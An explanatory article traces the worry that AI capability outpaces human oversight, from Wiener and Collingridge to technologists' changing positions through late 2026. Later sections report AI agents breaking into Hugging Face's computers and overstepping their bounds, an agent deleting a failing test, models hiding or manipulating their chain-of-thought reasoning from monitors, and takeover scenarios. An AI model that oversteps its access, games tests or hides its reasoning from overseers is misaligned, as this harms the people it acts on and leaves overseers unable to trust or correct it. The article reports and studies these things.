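# Fast AI progress and the neglect of oversight and misuse: the concern and how technologists' views of it have changed

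## What the concern says and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or summarising a contract. One long-standing concern is that AI systems gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise them. On this view, the people in charge then check less than they should or let harmful uses pass, and the public ends up with less say over its own affairs, or with less to do that seems worth doing. Scientists argued over parts of this concern in the 1960s, in relation to machines that played checkers.

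Oversight means people or institutions watching what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as committing fraud or breaking into computers. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models so far or close to it, and agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps without a person spelling out each one. Agents make oversight harder because someone who reviews only the finished work does not see the hundreds of steps behind it.

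### Four claims in a chain

The concern is easier to examine as a chain of separate claims:

1. AI gains capability faster than oversight improves.
2. Those in charge check less, or let misuse pass.
3. Decisions move from people to machines.
4. People lose agency, the ability to make and carry out decisions that shape their lives and societies, or they lose a sense of purpose.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose nobody in an office has checked the payroll program for ten years. The program has not changed in that time, so rapid progress did not cause the lapse. But the program still determines what each employee is paid, and an employee with a wrong payslip has nobody to dispute it with.

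Capability can also grow faster than oversight even if no one becomes careless. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes that outside assessors test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and that the government have the power to block a release. If this scheme worked, a gap between capability and oversight would delay releases rather than reduce checking, but decisions and jobs could still move to the models that passed the tests.

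People can lose agency even when machines decide nothing. Amodei also describes AI that could infer the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information; officials who used it for repression would be making the decisions themselves. Machines can also take over a task without making it pointless for people. Amodei notes that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, although computers play both better. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, dispute how widely this reassurance applies, but their argument does not depend on people failing to check AI either.

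### Being unable to oversee, and neglecting to

The claim about checking covers two different failures, one of which is that people are unable to check a system's actions in time. For example, trading programs on a stock exchange place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, so no supervisor, however diligent, can judge each order before it takes effect. Exchanges therefore use circuit-breakers, which slow or halt trading so that people can catch up. A legal scholar writing on a University of Oxford law blog in 2020 doubted that such measures would deal with all the problems that the speed of AI systems raises.

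A manager might ask an AI system to summarise a supplier's contract, then sign it based on the summary alone, even though she has the contract on her desk and a free afternoon to read it. This is neglect, because she could have checked the summary against the original. One likely cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The difference between inability and neglect matters because the remedies differ. Slower machines or better monitoring tools help an overseer who cannot keep up, but they do little for a manager who doesn't open the contract. When an error slips through, the useful test is whether a diligent person with the same time and information would have caught it. Neglect can also cause inability. If a firm sets a thousand agents to work and employs two reviewers, its own choice has made oversight impossible for them.

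### Wiener and the fast machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early and careful version of the speed argument. He had pioneered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so always stays open to human correction.

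Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program. A simple program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, adds them up for each possible move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and shifts the weights towards those that went with wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better than their programmers and used tactics that nobody had foreseen.

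The argument requires only that a machine act faster than people can understand and correct it. The machine need not be cleverer than its maker, let alone a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished its task, when criticism can no longer change the result. Similarly, by the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it.

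Wiener then argued that an off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because his body no longer signals its position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, may go bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

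Wiener therefore concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem, or how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Wiener's argument applies only where the action is fast and hard to undo, so it excludes many systems. A spam filter, for example, works in milliseconds, but its user can recover a wrongly blocked email the next day.

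Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine has a will and said that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel may be right about the will, but that doesn't answer the argument about speed, because the bottle factory bankrupts its owner while doing exactly what its program prescribes.

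By 1964 Wiener was emphasizing a different danger. In a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger of computers was essentially "intellectual laziness". He complained that people were so taken with gadgets that they let the machine settle how they should use it, out of an unwillingness to decide for themselves that might as well be called cowardice. He estimated that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, but gave no data. This charge of neglect does not depend on the machines being powerful. In the same interview, he thought it would be a long time, if ever, before a computer learned more than a person. He also expected computers to take many more jobs, and said society would have to stop valuing people by the jobs they do. Within four years, Wiener had made both the case from inability and the case from neglect, and had already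 seen that the question of purpose would follow.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Wiener wrote mostly about an operator and a machine, but David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem for whole societies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The philosopher Marvin Croy lays out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early on they can change it easily but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they do, change is slow and expensive because other technologies have come to depend on this one. Collingridge's example was the car, which was still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. Anyone can see the pollution now, but altering the car means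 altering much else.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that groups with an interest in a technology gather around it and obstruct late attempts to control it. This obstacle is political and differs from the inability Wiener described, because engineers may know what to change and have the means to change it but still be outvoted.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. Because he considered early prediction hopeless, he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes would come to light quickly and be easy to correct. In 2018, Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open and to build systems that tolerate error.

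Croy found a flaw in the remedy. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have decided how much to spend on a system for monitoring it. Croy answered that people are never quite so ignorant, or at least don't stay so for long. Most technologies, he argued, are somewhere between the stage when nobody can predict their effects and the stage when they are hard to change, and people can make moderately reliable predictions about them. The electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

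AI looks more like Croy's middle ground than like the pure dilemma. Amodei, who mentions Collingridge's dilemma by name, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. The company decided to support laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and by Amodei's account only the evidence of 2026 justified going further. Anthropic had become cautious through experience with its own voluntary rules. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, items that matter very little could easily take up 95 per cent of the effort. But he also worries in the same essay that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei runs a company that these laws would bind, which is a reason to treat his defence of the lighter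 rules with some reserve. Still, the example shows how speed worsens Collingridge's dilemma, because faster development shortens the time between when it is too early to regulate a technology well and when it is too late.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the public side of this the "pacing problem", the tendency of law and ethics to lag behind a fast-changing technology. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, the pacing problem would remain even if everybody agreed on what the harms were, because institutions would still need time to act on them.

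Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that the gap between technology and law was widening both because technology was advancing faster and because legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower to react. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades, and he found similar growth in the reading and writing of DNA. Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, observed that a regulation often reflects a technology as it was at one moment, even though the technology is already changing.

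Speed is a poor explanation for one of Marchant's examples. The US Congress tied its air-quality requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Askland remarked that anyone paying serious attention would have seen the conflict coming. If so, the problem was neglect, and faster procedures would not have fixed it. In the foreword, the philosopher Peter French did not separate slowness from neglect when he described institutions as "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology.

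Critics have also questioned the idea of a race between technology and law. A blog post, Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), traced part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society as an outside force. People choose what to fund and release, so they could also narrow the gap by slowing the technology. That is a fair objection to treating the pace as fixed, but a legislature that needs years to pass a law is still late even if people control the pace. Askland responded to a different objection, that law can wait until a product nears the public. He argued that lawmakers who start late have more to learn at once, and that the design may by then be too embedded to change.

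Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He grants that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, since they hold grave powers. He also thinks the lag could delay treatments that work, because drug regulators typically spend seven to eight years on a new medicine and a flood of AI-designed candidates could overwhelm them.

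### How fast AI is moving now

AI progress may speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of producing more capable AI, which then does the same. If this takes hold, each round could be shorter than the last and involve fewer people.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a set of tasks takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for the stricter 80 per cent horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months, which means growing eightfold in a year.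 But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its present tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours. The strongest model on its chart had already reached that limit, so the chart cannot show how much further the best models have gone since.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch's September 2026 data insight on the index reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave a rate of about 15 points a year. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The points don't correspond to any everyday unit, so a steady climb on the index can be consistent with a regular doubling of time horizons.

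Both measures describe what models can do in tests. A model that completes a long task half the time fails the other half, and the horizon doesn't measure whether a person could tell the failures from the successes. Neither measure counts frauds, intrusions or the decisions people have handed over to AI. Most importantly, both measure only capability. Judging whether capability is growing faster than oversight also requires a record of how well, and how often, people catch and correct what AI systems do.

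## What technologists said from 2000 to 2023

Nobody had such measurements in 2000, so technologists who worried about AI reasoned from forecasts about computer chips. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal.

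### Joy and the drift into dependence

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. Joy called the crimes murderous, but he didn't think they were reason enough to dismiss Kaczynski's argument.

Kaczynski supposed that machines come to do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, though people never vote to hand over power and the machines never seize it. Society eventually becomes so complex that nobody can make the necessary decisions without the machines, and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". For example, a city might let software balance its electricity grid because the software causes fewer blackouts, and stop training engineers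 to do it. Ten years later, the city could still turn the software off, but nobody would be able to run the grid without it.

In this story, a series of sensible choices leaves people unable to oversee the system. Nobody has to be lazy, whereas Norbert Wiener had blamed laziness for people's reliance on machines. The argument assumes that nobody pays to maintain human skills. A city could make its engineers run the grid by hand every month, although a cheaper rival might not.

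Kaczynski also considered a future in which a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. He argued that even a kind elite would have to supply the public with hobbies and give treatment to anyone who was dissatisfied. People might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals. In this scenario, people lose their purpose even though humans oversee the machines well.

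Joy worried most about misuse. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, which would let small groups cause mass destruction. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves, so an engineered germ, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release.

Joy explained why he had changed his mind. Until 1999 he had expected chips to stop improving around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that progress could continue for another 30 years. He thought that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He had also learned from a career of trying to make software reliable that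 people overestimate their ability to design things.

His remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be as dangerous as the threats. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended. But he admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to inspect, since the same laboratory might produce a cure or a weapon, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because a company that gives up AI research may lose its business, a risk governments don't face when they give up biological weapons.

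Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whom Joy consulted, replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That does little to answer Kaczynski's argument, because getting used to each change is how the drift happens. Brown and Duguid, who also replied to Joy, recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. The comparison fits part of Joy's essay, because he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade and self-replicating nanomachines to be likely within 20 years, and neither happened. But computing power kept growing by other means, so his date for capable machines has proved more accurate than his reason for it.

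### Warnings and dismissals, 2014 to 2017

The next prominent warnings were about AI itself. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, agreed with Musk in a Reddit question session in January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs first and superintelligence to become a concern a few decades later.

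All three feared loss of control. Hawking's version extends Wiener's argument about how fast machines act to how fast they improve. Musk also called for regulating AI before it causes harm. In 2017 he told US state governors that regulators usually respond after things have gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought job losses deserved the attention instead. His comparison is persuasive only if the danger is distant enough to leave time for a solution. In a July 2017 broadcast, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called warnings of doomsday irresponsible, saying that AI could make cars safer and help doctors diagnose disease. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding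 of the subject was limited.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, changed his position twice. In 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans and that the future was frightening. By 2018 he had withdrawn the warning, saying he no longer believed faster chips would make machines think as people do. Fortune (2023) then reported that he had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. His stated reason for withdrawing the warning depended on what machines could do, so advances in their abilities could give him reason to reconsider.

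### The pause letter and Hinton's change of mind

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, both signed it. The institute's website eventually listed 31,810 signatures.

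Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) shows that signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter alleged both inability and neglect in the oversight of AI. They wrote that labs were racing to build digital minds that even their creators did not understand, and that nobody was planning for AI with the care and resources it required. OpenAI had said that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and the signatories answered, "That point is now."

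The proposed six-month pause was narrower than headlines suggested. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. According to Fortune, the signatories also wanted liability rules for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and new regulatory authorities. Six months might be enough to agree on safety tests, but it is very little time to create a regulator. Four months after the letter, WRAL TechWire (2023) reported that Musk had announced his own AI company.

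Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind was significant because his work on neural networks underlies today's AI. *The New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, though without much confidence.

Hinton had assumed computer models would improve as they became more like brains, but he now suspected they already had an advantage over brains. Identical copies of a model can each study different material and share what they learn directly, while people have to explain what they learn to each other slowly. He feared misuse by "bad actors" and loss of control, and he thought companies should not scale up their systems until they knew whether they could control them.

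### Altman's request and the extinction statement

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate his industry. He suggested that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that a new agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for international rules, and argued that the United States had leverage because few suppliers make the necessary chips.

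Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with Altman's proposal for an agency that would decide whether a company could release an AI model. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that existing regulators should govern particular uses of AI according to their risk. A regulator might, for example, write rules for software that screens job applicants.

A senator read out an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked whether he had jobs in mind. Altman spoke about jobs, and named his worst fear only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not done so. He said it was the industry causing "significant harm to the world". He was more specific about manipulation, and called the power of AI models to persuade people one of his greatest concerns. Altman, whose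 company sells such models, also worried that improvements in them would lead users to apply less of their own judgement to the answers. He offered no measurements, and added that users are more capable than people often assume.

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, argued that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI. The pause letter made the same argument but called for stopping training to provide that time, while Altman wanted companies to release models gradually and learn from how people used them. His approach works only if releases are far enough apart for people to adjust. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months but released it only about four months after ChatGPT. By 2025, Altman was warning senators against rules that would slow America down (Fortune, 2025).

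Altman, Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which appeared on 30 May. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI developers had endorsed it. Its single sentence ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no remedy, which explains how people who wanted to stop training could agree with people who were still doing it. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks to tackle at the same time as the risk of extinction.

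The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company can benefit when people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. This motive fits Altman better than Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but they don't show how large it is.

The biggest change by 2023 was in who was giving the warnings. Between 2014 and 2017, Ng and Zuckerberg had dismissed the danger while their companies built AI. Musk and Altman, who helped to found OpenAI in 2015, were exceptions, but by 2023 the leaders of rival developers were warning about their own work. Timescales had also shortened, although the evidence for that is weaker. Joy had looked 30 years ahead and Gates several decades, while Hinton's new range began at five years. However, the one-sentence statement gives no timescale,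 and Marcus told the senators that AI able to replace a large fraction of human jobs might be 50 years away.

### Gates and Andreessen

Gates took a calmer view that July in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He acknowledged the fear that a future AI might want to get rid of people, but WRAL TechWire noted that he concentrated on present or near-term risks, including faked videos, automated cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wanted security teams to use AI to find software flaws before criminals did, and governments to help workers retrain. Thurrott reported that he also wanted a global body similar to the IAEA. His emphasis had shifted since 2015, but he did not withdraw his earlier concern.

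Gates wrote that the best reason for confidence was that people had managed such risks before, as with cars and the internet. David Collingridge had drawn a gloomier lesson from the car. The precedent shows that societies can recover from mistakes with a technology, but it is weaker evidence that they will notice those mistakes early, especially if AI develops faster than cars did.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) thought the real danger was slowing down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he endorsed accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. He argued that because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, any delay would kill people, and he called those deaths "a form of murder". He is right that delay can kill, but a fair count would also include people AI might harm through accidents or misuse, and he does not attempt one. He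 lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, along with "trust and safety", the industry's name for its work against abuse. His firm invests in technology companies, so he stood to gain from faster development.

Andreessen conceded it was "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people, but thought the freedom that comes with material abundance would more than make up for it. He also argued that work would not run out, because human wants are infinite. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from having one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing.

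Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but does not guarantee that they can live on what they earn. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy had quoted in 2000, described how robot industries might bid up the price of energy and land until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

| Person | Year | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2000 | Mass destruction by small groups; dependence on machines | Give up some research |
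| Musk | 2014–2017 | Loss of control | Regulate before harm occurs |
| Hawking | 2014 | AI that improves itself faster than people can | None in his BBC warning |
| Gates | 2015 | Superintelligence, decades away | None in his Reddit answer |
| Ng | 2015 | Lost jobs | Discuss jobs rather than evil AI |
| Wozniak | 2015 | Computers taking over; he withdrew this by 2018 | A pause, which he backed in 2023 |
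| Zuckerberg | 2017 | Alarm that holds back useful AI | Keep building |
| Bengio and other signatories | 2023 | A race to build systems nobody understands | Pause training for six months |
| Hinton | 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Establish control before scaling up |
| Altman | 2023 | Manipulation; users who stop checking | Licences, testing and a new agency |
| Gates | 2023 | Present misuse and lost jobs | New laws, better defences and a global body |
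| Andreessen | 2023 | Slower progress | Speed up development |

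## How technologists' views changed from 2024 to 2026

In May 2023 the heads of three rival AI companies agreed that AI might cause human extinction. Two years later one of them, Sam Altman, told senators that strict rules would make America lose its lead. Eighteen months after that, he proposed a limit on how intelligent AI should become compared with people. People can change their minds about how dangerous AI is, when the danger will come, or what should be done about it. They often changed what they wanted done without announcing a new estimate of the danger, as Altman did in 2025.

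### The retreat from caution in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike resigned. They had led the team that studied how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI then broke the team up. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company could do this work but was giving it too little support. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to punish staff who criticise them over risks.

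Governments were also changing their emphasis. Britain named its international meeting in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit, while France named the one it hosted in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the meeting a missed opportunity.

In 2023, Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. But in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*, he said it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models. In an essay the following month, which AI News quoted, he wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out".

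In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He explained in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he was speaking more forcefully because more powerful systems were getting closer. When Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he objected that AI was moving too fast for such a ban. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wanted a national rule requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers.

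Meanwhile, his company, Anthropic, loosened one of its own promises. In 2023 it had committed to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time any of its models needed the third. The definition was to include "warning sign" tests to show when a model was nearing the fourth level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the warning sign tests were still missing. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Because Anthropic can revise its promises on its own, outsiders have less reason to rely on them.

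Independent scientists kept warning about the dangers of AI while others pulled back. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei wrote an essay in 2024 about the good AI could do, and in January 2026 he published a 20,000-word companion about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He compared the coming years to a rite of passage and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to get through it. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The business site Quartz wrote that the essay also read as "a positioning statement" for a company with a lot of money at stake.

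By June Amodei wanted binding tests instead of the disclosure rules he had supported until then. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He changed his position because, he wrote, Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model had proved that AI could endanger banks and essential services through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and said the most powerful systems might one day need rules more like those for nuclear material.

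Amodei had believed since at least 2023 that such dangers were coming, so he changed his mind more about the remedy than about the danger. The evidence that persuaded him was unusual because his own company had produced it by building the model. OpenAI's tone that June was still more cheerful. In *Built for broad benefit*, it called itself optimistic about AI and "clear-eyed about the risks".

### Pachocki and the limits of monitoring

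During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven weeks later Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published his own warning.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. By September 2026 his timeline was much shorter. Based on results inside OpenAI, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed until AI was improving itself. He thought that within a few years AI might advance as much as it had since 2023, or more, and do an increasing share of the work behind those advances.

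His main evidence concerned monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text researchers call the chain of thought. If an agent repairing a program writes that it could just delete the test the program keeps failing, a person who reads the chain of thought can catch the trick even if the finished work looks right. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its chain of thought, because a model that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning might keep cheating without mentioning it.

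Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. The problem is inability rather than neglect, because even a careful reader cannot find a plan that the model never wrote. Pachocki gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the method is becoming less reliable. The admission is awkward for OpenAI because he described the method as its "primary bet" for checking whether its other safety techniques work.

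Pachocki also acknowledged that those techniques have limits. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but the model may not apply them in situations unlike its training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but overstepped their bounds in other ways. Developers can instead train a model on examples of good conduct, but he worried that later training on very hard goals can teach the model to reinterpret its good principles to permit whatever achieves the goal.

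Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, which auditors or governments could then enforce. He took seriously the opposing argument that people need much smarter AI quickly to defend against dangerous AI, but he did not accept it as an excuse for recklessness.

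OpenAI nevertheless continued to aim its research at AI that improves itself, and Pachocki defended this as the only way to stay at the frontier. Every competitor could give the same reason for not slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had published his essay alongside figures on the pace of its research. In mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People were still heavily involved, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

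### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability gains should slow enough for safety work to keep up, which he called pacing. Three months earlier, his remedy had been to test models before release. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents similar to the one in that attack could take over the entire internet.

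Some AI workers wanted a slowdown too. Amodei linked his proposal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quoted Coxon's accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". By late November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many employees of both companies believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

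Altman endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) described an earlier interview, in August, in which he worried that a few companies or people would end up controlling AI. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*, his 14 September post put losing control to AI first and concentrated power second. He also wanted developers to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system will be safe, before the most advanced training. This was a large change from May 2025, when he opposed government approval even for finished models. But his safety cases did not yet depend on a regulator's consent.

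According to Ya Libnan, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction of Amodei's proposal. Musk had been warning about loss of control since 2014, and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement in 2023. On 30 November, Hassabis went further and endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

Mark Zuckerberg's views changed less. In 2017 he had called warnings of doomsday irresponsible. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that he had cited Meta's delay of the Muse model and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He was now holding back a product over safety concerns, but he still preferred to leave such decisions to each company.

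### Christiano, Wang and Altman in November

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers and that made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company. In a statement the next day, quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term".

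Christiano went further that November in Toronto, in a series of lectures named after Hinton. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text. He thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he did not expect them to be that reckless, but still called the risk exceptionally high.

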